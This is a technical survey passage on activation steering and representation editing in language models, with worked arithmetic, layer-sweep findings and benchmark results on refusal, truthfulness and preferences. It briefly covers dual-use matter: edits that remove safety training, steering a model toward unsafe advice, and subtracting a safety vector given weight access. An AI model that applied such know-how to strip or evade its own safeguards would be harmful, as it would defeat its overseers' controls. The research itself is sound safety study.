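# Editing the internal representations of language models at selected layers: effects on preferences, jailbreak resistance and hallucination

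## What is edited, and which behaviours are at stake

Representation editing is a family of methods that change how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing the user's prompt. Someone with access to the model's internals picks one or more of its layers, the successive processing steps between input and output, and shifts the values there in a direction that earlier measurements have linked to some behaviour, such as telling the truth or refusing a dangerous request. They can apply the shift each time the model runs or make it permanent with a short round of training. Researchers also call these methods representation engineering, activation engineering and activation steering, though the terms differ slightly in scope.

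Much of the safety work in this field aims to change which of two answers a model tends to give, make it resist prompts designed to extract harmful material, or reduce the false statements it makes with confidence. Most published trials use open models, whose weights anyone can download, with 2 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The developers of the strongest commercial systems do not give outsiders access to their models' activations, so the published trials are indirect evidence about those systems.

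### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given a text, a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that the model first looks up each token in a table to retrieve a fixed list of numbers, called the embedding. In the simplest designs, it then adds a second list that encodes the token's position. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in some early editing experiments, has 1,600 numbers in each list. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

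The list then passes through the layers, of which a small model has about 12 and a large one 96 or more. Each layer performs two operations. Attention weighs the current token and the earlier ones by their relevance and brings in information from them: in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the list for "it" takes in material from "chicken" and "road". A feedforward network then transforms the list on its own, without reference to other tokens. Neither operation overwrites what was there. Each computes an update of the same length as the list and adds it on, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses as

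new list = old list + attention update + feedforward update.

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which is usually credited with this picture, describes the stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but which does no processing itself. An edit changes an activation, or representation, which is the list of numbers for one token at one layer.

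After the last layer, the model rescales the final list and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model then draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Jurafsky and Martin note that the stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually represents the next one near the top. This is some reason to expect the choice of layer to matter.

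Later layers receive information about the prompt only through the stream. If someone adds a vector (a list of the same length) just before layer 16, that layer and every later one compute their updates from the altered values. According to Elhage and colleagues, information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, so the addition can reach the final scores, and attention can carry it to later tokens. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gives a showcase example. The unedited model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. When the researchers subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result midway through the layers, the continuation became "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

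Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, offer several explanations for why an edited model still produces fluent sentences and not noise. Trained models already represent concepts such as refusal and honesty, so an edit only has to promote something that is there. Networks also tolerate small disturbances. Modest random noise barely affects their performance, and a vector computed from the model's own activations may leave the edited values within their usual range. Many methods also assume the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and that moving along that direction strengthens the concept. This seems to hold for many concepts but not for all. The days of the week, for instance, are arranged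 in a circle. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components remove information that others have added. If so, a later layer could partly undo an edit.

### Origins

The idea is older than today's chat models. Turner and colleagues trace it to image generators, in which researchers had shifted activations along a direction that corresponds to smiling, and to two earlier methods for text. A 2020 system used a separate classifier to perturb a language model's activations, and work from 2022 searched for a "steering vector" by repeated optimisation, with a new search for each vector. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which replaces the search with a single subtraction between the model's activations on two prompts. Independently, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, shifted the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel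 units that make up an attention step, towards truthful answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, then combined such methods in a wider programme for reading concepts from a model's activations and controlling the model through them. They also added a version that trains the change into the model, and listed hallucination and jailbreaking among the problems they hoped to address.

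In *Adversarial Representation Engineering*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) argued that adding a fixed vector can disrupt the model and depends heavily on carefully chosen settings. They instead trained the model against a small classifier of its activations, and tested the method on jailbreaks and hallucination. In *Iter-AHMCL*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) addressed only hallucination, using two auxiliary models for guidance, one trained to hallucinate less and the other more. In their 2025 survey, Wehner and colleagues counted 17 successful experiments and one failure at steering truthfulness, and ten successes and one failure for refusal. They warn that failed experiments are less likely to be published, so the tally can't be used to estimate how often a new attempt would work. *REVEAL* (October 2026) still traces the field to the 2023 papers, and adds that the measured effect of steering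 depends on how the evaluation is designed.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and filtering

Developers have other ways to change what a model's users receive, and these differ in what they require and in where they act.

| Approach | What it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The ability to send text to the model | The input |
| Fine-tuning on preference data | Pairs of answers with the better one marked; access to the weights; computing power for training | The weights |
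| Filtering outputs | A second model or a set of rules to check each answer | What reaches the user, but not the model |
| Representation editing | Access to activations; contrasting examples, from a single pair to a few hundred | Activations at chosen layers, or weights trained to produce the altered activations |

The operator can turn a run-time edit up, down or off for each request, whereas a fine-tuned model has the same weights for everyone. The edit also takes up no room in the prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, takes little compute to run and can be combined with prompting. An edit may also protect against jailbreaks better than an instruction in the prompt, because a user can write text that counteracts the instruction but has no direct way to remove the edit by typing. This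 protection does not hold against someone with access to the weights, who can subtract the added vector.

Representation editing overlaps with fine-tuning. Zou and colleagues train small add-on matrices until the model's activations approach the edited ones, then merge the matrices into the model, so the change adds no computation at run time. This alters weights, as fine-tuning does, but the training target is a set of activations rather than desired answers. Wehner and colleagues prefer the broader name "representation engineering" because it also covers changes to weights.

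It is harder to say whether edits work better than the alternatives. Wehner and colleagues tallied published comparisons and found that edits controlled the target behaviour better than prompting in 18 and worse in 7. Against fine-tuning, edits did better in 18, equally well in 3 and worse in 5. Wehner and colleagues caution that the count is biased because most of these figures come from papers proposing an edit. In AxBench, a benchmark that compared several editing methods with prompting under the same conditions, prompting was better at steering concrete topics. The tally therefore shows that edits are competitive, but not that they are superior. All four papers that combined an edit with another method reported better control than with either alone.

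### The three behaviours

In this literature, a model "prefers" whichever of two candidate answers to a prompt it is more likely to produce. This describes a tendency and doesn't imply that the model wants anything. The word "preference" also refers to people's preferences, since the usual goal is to bring the model's tendencies into line with the choices that human raters make between pairs of answers. Some trials aim at this general agreement with raters, while others aim at a narrower tendency, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or favouring short-term rewards.

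Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get the answer anyway, and jailbreak resistance is the model's ability to keep refusing. Edits can increase or reduce this resistance. Zhang and colleagues used one framework both to strengthen a model's safety training and to remove it.

Hallucination covers several failures. A model may recall something falsely, such as by repeating a popular myth or giving the wrong date for a battle. It may contradict text it was given, such as by reporting a notice period of 60 days from a contract that specifies 30. Or it may fail to abstain, inventing an answer when neither its training nor the supplied text contains one. Li and colleagues illustrate the first failure with a question whose reference answer is that scholars thought the Earth was round, and the last with a question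 whose reference answer is "I have no comment".

An edit that fixes one of these failures may not help with the others. Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which means not asserting falsehoods, from honesty, which means asserting what the model internally represents as true. An edit that improves honesty can help a model state facts that it has learned but fails to state, but not facts it never learned, where it should abstain. Wehner and colleagues also describe work that controls whether an answer draws on learned knowledge or on the text in the prompt. Relying more on the prompt should make the answer less likely to contradict a supplied document, but any errors in the document will pass into the answer.

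A model refuses a request because it is harmful and abstains from a question because it lacks the information to answer. The two are easily confused because either can produce the reply "I can't help with that". An edit that made a model decline more of everything could improve its scores on both jailbreak resistance and hallucination while making it less useful.

### How the trials keep score

For jailbreaks, the main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Lower is better, but a model that refused every request would score zero. Careful trials therefore also report the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses because they look harmful, such as the typical test item "How do I kill a Python process?" Neither rate is very informative alone, and both depend on which requests the testers chose and on who or what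 judged whether a response was a refusal.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the most common test of truthfulness. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, from health to politics, designed so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested in the paper was truthful on 58% of the questions, and people were truthful on 94%. That gap is 36 percentage points, but it also means people scored 62% higher in relative terms, so it helps to check which kind of figure a paper reports.

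TruthfulQA accuracy can be measured in more than one way. In the generation version, the model writes an answer, and two judge models fine-tuned from GPT-3 assess whether it is true and whether it is informative. The main score multiplies the rate of true answers by the rate of informative ones. If only truth counted, a model could get a perfect score by replying "I have no comment" to every question. Li and colleagues found that the judges rated answers as true slightly more often than human evaluators did, and as informative slightly less often. The multiple-choice version known as MC1, as Wu and colleagues explain it, compares the probabilities that the model gives to four or five listed answers and counts a question as correct if the true answer ranks first. Random guessing would therefore score between 20% and 25%. Both versions mainly measure one kind of false recall, the repetition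 of popular errors. Neither tests whether a model contradicts a supplied document, and MC1 gives little indication of whether a model would abstain when writing freely.

Preference trials often have no single correct answer, so many use a second model as a judge. The judge receives two answers to the same prompt, one from the edited model and one from the unedited model, and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it picks the edited model's answer, and 50% means no difference. Judge models tend to favour longer answers, and the order in which the answers appear can affect their choice, so a win rate of 55% from one judge and one ordering is weak evidence of improvement.

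## How an edit is computed and applied

Most edits that act at run time follow the same procedure. A researcher collects examples that differ in one respect, records the model's activations on them, and reduces the recordings to one direction. They then use held-out examples to choose a layer and a steering strength. Finally, they apply the edit to new prompts and check that the model still writes fluently. With further work, they can build the edit into the weights.

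### Collecting examples and recording activations

The examples determine what the direction represents. If the formal texts in a collection are also longer than the informal ones, the direction will mix formality with length, so researchers try to hold everything else constant. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) combines 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", to get 10,000 contrasting pairs. Both halves of a pair contain the same instruction, so its topic cancels out. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions, each appearing twice with a different answer letter at the end.

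Zou and colleagues often work without labelled examples. To find a direction for honesty, they give the model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

A third option is to have the model write answers and a second model label them. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this for truthfulness, then repeated the labeling with a different judge. The two judges agreed on 342 of 408 answers. Edits based on either judge's labels raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TruthfulQA, from 40.3% to 53.1% with one judge and to 50.6% with the other. The method therefore tolerates some disagreement about labels, though nobody checked either judge against human verdicts in this test.

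A text of 50 tokens has 50 activations at every layer, so researchers must also choose which to record. Many record only the activation at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the next token from that position. Sun and colleagues average over all the tokens of the answer. Lee and colleagues average over the refusing or complying words when they want a direction for behaviour, and over the whole prompt when they want one for the prompt's subject. The best position can depend on the layer. In one of Zou and colleagues' tests, the token for the word "happiness" gave accurate readings in the middle layers, while the last token gave accurate readings in both the middle and later layers.

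### Four ways to find a direction

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two formal sentences give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two informal ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3).

The simplest method is the difference of means:

v = average of formal activations − average of informal activations = (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1).

This vector has length √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16. Formality goes with a higher first number and a slightly lower second one.

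Im and Li prove that the difference of means is the best single vector to add to every h⁻ to bring it close to h⁺, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the two activations in a pair. The best vector v is the one that minimizes the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖². Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻), which equals the difference of means. The proof holds for any set of pairs with finite averages. However, it concerns distances between activations and doesn't show that the model's answers will change as intended. The vector is also optimal only on average, so it may suit some inputs badly.

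The second method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Researchers can apply it to the activations or to the differences within pairs. It gives (3, −1) again for the four activations above, but only because formality is the largest source of variation among them. If the sentences had differed more in topic than in formality, the leading component would have reflected topic instead. PCA also gives an axis without a sign, so researchers have to work out which end is formal.

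Applying PCA to differences has a trap. Pair the sentences in order, and the differences are (2, 0) and (4, −2). PCA normally subtracts the average first, and the average difference is the very thing the researcher wants. What remains is (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the leading component is (1, −1), about 27 degrees off. Zou and colleagues avoid this by flipping the sign of every other difference. With the second one flipped, the points are (2, 0) and (−4, 2), and subtracting their average leaves (3, −1) and (−3, 1), which recovers the original direction. (They also rescale each difference to length 1, which this example leaves out.)

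The third method trains a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, to tell the two groups apart and uses its weights as the direction. Im and Li point out that when the weights start near zero, the first training step goes roughly in the direction of the difference of means, but later steps can depart from it. In the example, the first number alone separates the groups, and long training brings the weights close to (1, 0). This direction sorts sentences well, but moving along it would leave the second number unchanged, even though formal sentences differ there too.

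The fourth method, direct optimisation, searches for an edit that produces the desired outputs. Wehner and colleagues describe a version for human preferences, in which the researcher freezes the weights, adds a vector v at some layer, and uses gradient descent to adjust v until the model gives more probability to the desired answers and less to the undesired ones. Each step calculates how small changes to the numbers in v would alter those probabilities, then adjusts v slightly to improve them. This method tests the effect on the output during the search, whereas the other three compare activations and rely on the assumption that whatever differs between the groups also drives behaviour. It takes more compute, because every step requires a pass back through the model. The search can also find a vector that raises the right probabilities even if the model doesn't use that direction to represent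 the concept.

Published comparisons mostly favour the difference of means. Zou and colleagues searched a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for a direction corresponding to how pleasant a scenario is. They cut 250 scenarios off halfway, had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether the first continuation was more positive. The logistic regression direction classified scenarios most accurately, but adding or subtracting it changed the continuations little or not at all. The difference of means did best across the tests overall, and PCA also did well. How accurately a direction classifies a concept is therefore a poor guide to how well it will steer the model.

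Im and Li edited a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13 and compared the difference of means, two forms of PCA and a classifier on seven behaviours. The difference of means had the highest accuracy on all seven. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the model chose the intended answer 90% of the time with the difference of means, 82% with the classifier and 68% with PCA on differences. On questions about self-awareness, the figures were 80%, 36% and 32% respectively.

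These margins may exaggerate the advantage. Im and Li scaled the PCA vectors to length 1 but left the difference of means at its natural length. They then multiplied every vector by a number between 0.5 and 3, chosen on validation data, so the PCA edits may have been too small. The two forms of PCA would usually point in different directions, but the average probabilities they gave the intended answer were within half a percentage point of each other on every behaviour, as would be expected if neither changed the model much. Their formula for PCA on differences also omits the sign flipping.

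*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked five editing methods on models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and found that none was best everywhere. Methods based on the difference of means were strong at reducing social bias, while PCA-based ones looked more promising for hallucination on certain models. The difference of means is still a sensible default because it takes little compute, needs no training and gives a vector with a sign and a length.

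### Adding, setting and gating

The most common operation is addition:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original activation, h′ the edited one and α the steering strength. To see the effect on formality, it helps to measure an activation's projection, which is how far it reaches along v. The unit vector, v divided by its length, is u = (0.95, −0.32), and the projection is the dot product h·u. The informal activation h = (1, 1) has a projection of 0.63. Moving it by 2 along the unit vector gives (2.90, 0.37), whose projection is 2.63. The two formal sentences have projections of 2.53 and 4.43, so the edited activation now falls within the formal range.

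The value of α needed for a given shift depends on the length of v. If v keeps its original length of 3.16, a shift of 2 requires α = 0.63. If the researcher has scaled v to length 1, the same shift requires α = 2. Values of α reported in different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, including those that need no change. The activation (5, 1) is already formal, and adding 2 raises its projection from 4.43 to 6.43, beyond anything in the examples. An alternative is to set the projection to a chosen value c:

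h′ = h + (c − h·u)u.

This changes only the activation's component along u. With c = 3.48, the average projection of the formal sentences, (1, 1) moves up to (3.70, 0.10) and (5, 1) moves down to (4.10, 1.30). With c = 0, the operation removes the component along u. But zero isn't necessarily neutral. The informal sentences have an average projection of 0.32, so setting the projection to 0 would make a sentence slightly less formal than a typical informal one. One of the methods in Siu and colleagues' benchmark therefore shifts the projection towards the average of the negative examples instead.

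Gating applies the edit only when the activation resembles some condition. Lee and colleagues call their version conditional activation steering. It uses a behaviour vector v, which changes what the model does, and a condition vector c, which represents a class of prompts:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv.

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way regardless of length. The function f equals 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Since proj_c h is a multiple of c, the similarity is just the size of the cosine between h and c, ignoring its sign. (In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through the tanh function, which limits extreme values.)

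The table applies the three operations to the formality example. For the gate, c = (0, 1) is assumed to mark replies to customers, and θ is set to 0.5. The similarity to c is 0.71 for (1, 1) and 0.20 for (5, 1), so only the first activation is edited.

| Operation | (1, 1) becomes | (5, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition of 2 along u | (2.90, 0.37) | (6.90, 0.37) |
| Setting the projection to 3.48 | (3.70, 0.10) | (4.10, 1.30) |
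| Gated addition of 2 along u | (2.90, 0.37) | (5, 1) |

In a real model, the check and the edit usually take place at different layers. Lee and colleagues used a grid search to find the layer and similarity threshold that best separated two sets of training prompts, and whether to edit above or below that threshold. They searched both options because, at some layers, the prompts of interest have the lower similarity. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the best rule found was to edit whenever the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048. Once a prompt meets the condition, the behaviour vector stays on for the rest of the answer.

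Lee and colleagues tested the gate on refusal, with 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to compute the vectors. In Hermes 2 Pro, the refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on the harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on the harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 Chat, the rates rose from 45.8% to 90.7% and from 0% to 2.2%, respectively. Without the gate, the same vector made the models refuse harmful and harmless prompts indiscriminately. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions rather than ones that merely look harmful, so the low refusal rates on them are only weak evidence about over-refusal.

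Because the gate is a yes-or-no test, operators can combine several. Lee and colleagues built rules that trigger a refusal if a prompt matches any of several categories. They also reversed the comparison so that a model answers only one kind of question. The reversed rule worked better for more distinct subjects. In tests, a model restricted to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

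A gate can also set the sign of an edit. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) addresses models that judge an argument by how believable its content is rather than by whether its logic is valid. The condition vector indicates whether the model is processing a valid argument, and the strength α is negative for valid arguments and positive for invalid ones. The better of two gates raised the accuracy of a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters by up to 15 percentage points.

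All of these operations use a vector that the researcher computed in advance. Zou and colleagues also tried computing a new vector for each input, which they call a contrast vector. The model processes the same text under two opposed instructions, and the difference between the resulting activations becomes the edit. If the researcher edits several layers at once, each edit changes what the next layer receives, so vectors computed beforehand no longer match the activations in later layers. Zou and colleagues therefore edit the earliest layer first and compute the next layer's vector from the edited model. This takes more than three times the usual computation. Some more elaborate methods estimate the value of the likely answer and adjust the activations to raise it. Others train the edit against a classifier, or restrict it so that activations on ordinary prompts barely change.

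### Choosing the layer and strength

The researcher now has one candidate direction per layer and has to pick a layer and a strength that is high enough to have an effect but not so high that the text becomes incoherent. Siu and colleagues search every second layer from a quarter to four fifths of the way through the model, with whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. In a 32-layer model, this gives nine layers and six non-zero strengths, or 54 combinations. They test each combination on validation examples and keep the one with the strongest effect on the target behaviour. The final score has to come from a separate test set, because the examples used to select the best of 54 combinations will make it look better than it is.

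Selecting only for the target behaviour favours drastic edits, so Siu and colleagues first discard combinations that change ordinary outputs too much. They run the edited and unedited models on everyday instructions and compare the probabilities that each gives to the next token after the prompt. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, commonly written as

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)),

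where P is the unedited model's distribution, Q the edited model's, and the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Siu and colleagues reject any combination of layer and strength whose average divergence exceeds 0.1. To give a sense of scale, suppose the original model is split evenly between two possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, an edit that shifts the split to about 71–29 has a divergence of 0.1.

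When Siu and colleagues switched off the filter, the selected edits became more effective against hallucination, but the unintended changes in other behaviours often more than doubled. They also tried gating in place of the filter. For hallucination, the gated edits were typically the most effective of the three settings and caused only slightly more unintended change than the filtered ones. Gating did worse for bias because the bias prompts looked so much like the everyday instructions used to calibrate the gate that the gate applied the edit when it shouldn't have.

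An edit with low divergence can still damage the model. The filter compares one token position on one kind of prompt, so it can miss damage that builds up over a long answer or appears only on unusual requests. A low average can also hide large changes on a few prompts.

Some researchers check the text that an edited model produces. Sun and colleagues tested each candidate edit on 20 short, simple prompts and discarded any that led to repetition, nonsense or no reply. This test is quick and catches broken models, but some of their models passed it despite having become noticeably worse at mathematics.

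### Making the edit permanent

A run-time edit needs software that interrupts the model's computation. Many systems for running models efficiently aren't designed for this, so developers may prefer to change the weights once and then run the model as usual.

Zou and colleagues do so with a method called low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA). It relies on low-rank adapters, a common tool for cheap fine-tuning. A layer of a network multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights W. The adapter leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, which *LIRA* (2026) writes as

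output = Wx + BAx.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so together they hold about 65,500 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. After training, the developer merges the adapter by adding BA to W.

To build the training target, Zou and colleagues take an instruction and an answer and present them to the original model in three versions: x, with no extra wording; x⁺, with a request such as "Give a truthful answer"; and x⁻, with a request for an untruthful one. Write R_l(x) for the original model's activations at layer l, and R′_l(x) for those of the model with adapters. The target at each chosen layer is

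T_l = R_l(x) + α[R_l(x⁺) − R_l(x⁻)] + βr_l,

where r_l is an optional fixed vector of the kind described above. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

L = Σ_l ‖m(R′_l(x) − T_l)‖₂,

added up over the training examples. The double bars denote ordinary Euclidean length, not squared. The mask m is zero for every token before the answer begins, so only activations on the answer count.

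For truthfulness, Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0, which drops the fixed vector. The adapted model receives only the plain version x. Training pushes its activations toward what they would be if the prompt had asked for the truth, with the effect of that request multiplied by five. The loss does not depend on which answer is correct, and the training instructions were not specifically about truthfulness. Training took 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each, with rank-8 adapters on part of the attention step. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Zou and colleagues attached the adapters to every second layer between 10 and 20, because later layers proved unstable.

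LoRRA raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 31.0% to 42.3%. Using a fixed vector at run time raised it to 34.1%, and using contrast vectors raised it to 47.9%. LoRRA achieved about two thirds of the gain from contrast vectors with almost no extra computation at run time.

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) also trains a small add-on with the weights frozen, but the add-on rewrites activations directly, and the training target is the desired output. The best-known version, LoReFT, computes

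h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The rows of R are a few perpendicular directions of length 1, and Rh gives the activation's current projections on them. LoReFT replaces these projections with Wh + b, where W is a small learned matrix and b is a learned list of numbers. With a single direction and W set to zero, this sets one projection to a fixed value, as in the formality example. LoReFT learns the directions as well as the values, and lets the values depend on the input. A simpler related method, RED (representation editing), learns one multiplier and one offset for each number in the activation: h′ = s ⊙ h + b, where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If every multiplier is 1, RED adds a fixed vector. Both methods can fit a task closely, but what they learn need not correspond to any concept a person could name.

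Steer2Edit needs no training by gradient descent. Sun and colleagues compute a difference of means for the attention step and the feedforward network at every layer, then use it to decide how to change individual components, meaning single attention heads and single neurons. A component with weights W turns its input h into an output Wh, which it adds to the residual stream. The change to its weights is

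ΔW = λuk̂ᵀ,

where u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, k̂ is Wᵀu scaled to length 1, and λ is the size of the change. On an input h, this adds λ(k̂·h)u to the component's output. Since k̂·h is proportional to u·(Wh), which is what the component already contributes along u, the edit strengthens or weakens an existing contribution and leaves the others alone. By comparison, a run-time vector adds the same amount whatever the input.

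To set λ, Sun and colleagues calculate g, the cosine between the steering vector and the component's output on an average input. A positive g means that the component usually pushes towards the behaviour, and a negative one that it pushes away. Then

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − τ, 0)/κ,

where the threshold τ and the scale κ come from a search on held-out data. With τ = 0.16 and κ = 0.04, a component with g = 0.10 stays as it is, while one with g = 0.36 gets λ = 5. Leaving most components untouched turned out to be essential. When Sun and colleagues removed the threshold and spread the changes over everything, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on unrelated tasks fell to zero.

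They report that, at matched accuracy on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit beat the strongest run-time method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. "Matched" here means that the competing edits had lowered accuracy too. The comparison with unedited models looks less favourable:

| Model | Target score, before → after | Accuracy on unrelated tasks, before → after |
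|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | Refusal under jailbreak attacks: 49.9% → 88.2% | 35.5% → 28.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion | Refusal under jailbreak attacks: 66.6% → 97.0% | 51.8% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Refusal under jailbreak attacks: 73.9% → 98.2% | 76.6% → 76.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | TruthfulQA: 40.3% → 53.1% | 65.8% → 62.7% |

The 70-billion-parameter model lost nearly a third of its accuracy, while the Qwen model, which handles images as well as text, lost almost none. Sun and colleagues chose the settings mainly by their effect on the target, so more cautious settings might have reduced accuracy less. They also fine-tuned models on the same small sets of examples. Fine-tuning all the weights gave results similar to run-time edits, while rank-1 adapters had very little effect. This was a weak form of fine-tuning, however, because it used only examples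 of the desired behaviour.

The size of λ also indicates which parts of a model matter for a behaviour. For refusal and truthfulness, the changes were mostly in a few attention heads, which for refusal were mainly in the later layers. Shortening the model's reasoning required small changes to neurons across many layers.

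## Layer sweeps: where in the model edits work

A layer sweep edits each layer in turn and compares the effects. The researcher uses the same method at every layer but computes a new vector from that layer's activations, because a direction that tracks formality at layer 10 may track nothing useful at layer 20. They edit one layer, run the test prompts, record how the behaviour changed, and remove the edit before editing the next. Most sweeps also try several steering strengths at each layer, as Siu and colleagues did.

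Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, ran such sweeps on multiple-choice questions about 13 behaviours. They added each layer's difference of means at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they computed the margin

log p(answer that shows the behaviour) − log p(other answer),

and then fitted a straight line to the seven margins. They call its slope steerability. A slope of 1 means that raising the strength by 1 raises the margin by 1, and a negative slope means that the edit pushes the model away from the behaviour it should strengthen. The layer with the highest average slope becomes the fixed layer for that behaviour.

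A layer may score low because its vector is a poor match for the behaviour, or because the remaining layers make little use of a good vector. A sweep alone can't separate these two causes.

### Why the middle?

In layer sweeps, edits often work best in the middle of the model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards unsafe advice. The rate of unsafe answers was highest at a middle layer and far lower at early and late layers. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) edited two 8-billion-parameter models and also found that the effective layers clustered in a middle band.

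The usual explanation is that early layers are still processing the meaning of the words, so they don't yet represent concepts like "this request is harmful" that an edit could shift. Late layers do represent them, but little computation remains for the edit to influence. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for the claim about early layers than for the one about late layers.

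The best-known evidence on early layers comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), which measured the cosine similarity between the activations of two harmless prompts, and between those of a harmless and a harmful one, at every layer of four chat models. The two curves overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle ones. Baek's seminar slides on the paper attribute the gap to safety training, citing a comparison with the models' pre-trained versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the same pattern and adds that the gap levels off after rising steeply. However, a small but consistent difference in an early layer would barely change cosine similarity, so early layers may still encode whether a prompt is harmful.

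The 2024 researchers then looked for the exact boundaries of the layers that contribute to safety. They multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a factor above 1, counted refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, and widened the range one layer at a time. Over-refusal should grow while each added layer contributes to safety, then shrink once the added layers dilute the effect. This method identified layers 6 to 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and layers 6 to 14 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Both models have 32 layers, so these "middle" layers end before the halfway point. Freezing the selected layers during later fine-tuning helped the models keep refusing harmful requests.

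The gap between harmful and harmless prompts has replicated better than the layer boundaries. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the similarity analysis with ten datasets and found a consistent zone where the two kinds of prompt separate. But they could not reproduce the over-refusal test, for which they had to build their own judge, and three datasets did not yield a unique set of layers. They also tested three methods that look for smaller safety regions, such as individual neurons. In most settings, the regions found with ten different datasets shared between 28% and 72% of their combined contents. This overlap fell sharply when they removed the parts that also matter for ordinary requests, from 62% to 16% for one method on Llama 2.

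The gap persists in late layers, which suggests that the harmful–harmless distinction is still available there, so its absence can't explain why edits have little effect. The small number of remaining layers may not explain it either, because when Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only the last three layers of the Qwen model on bad medical advice, it learned to give such advice readily. Fine-tuning may work better than steering in late layers because retrained weights can respond differently to each token, while a steering vector adds the same numbers at every token.

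### Exchanging parts between two models

Another way to find out where a behaviour arises is to move activations or weights between a model that shows it and one that doesn't. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, did this for human preferences with Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model with 16 layers, and its instruction-tuned version. The test set was 80 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Chaudhury ran both models on the same text, replaced one layer's activations in the base model with those from the tuned model, and measured the change in

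log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer).

The replacement raised this margin most in the middle layers and had little effect in the early and late ones. Chaudhury then predicted the gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer, using a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient. At layer 9, replacing only the four main directions of the activations gave about the same gain as replacing the full activations (161.6 against 160.3).

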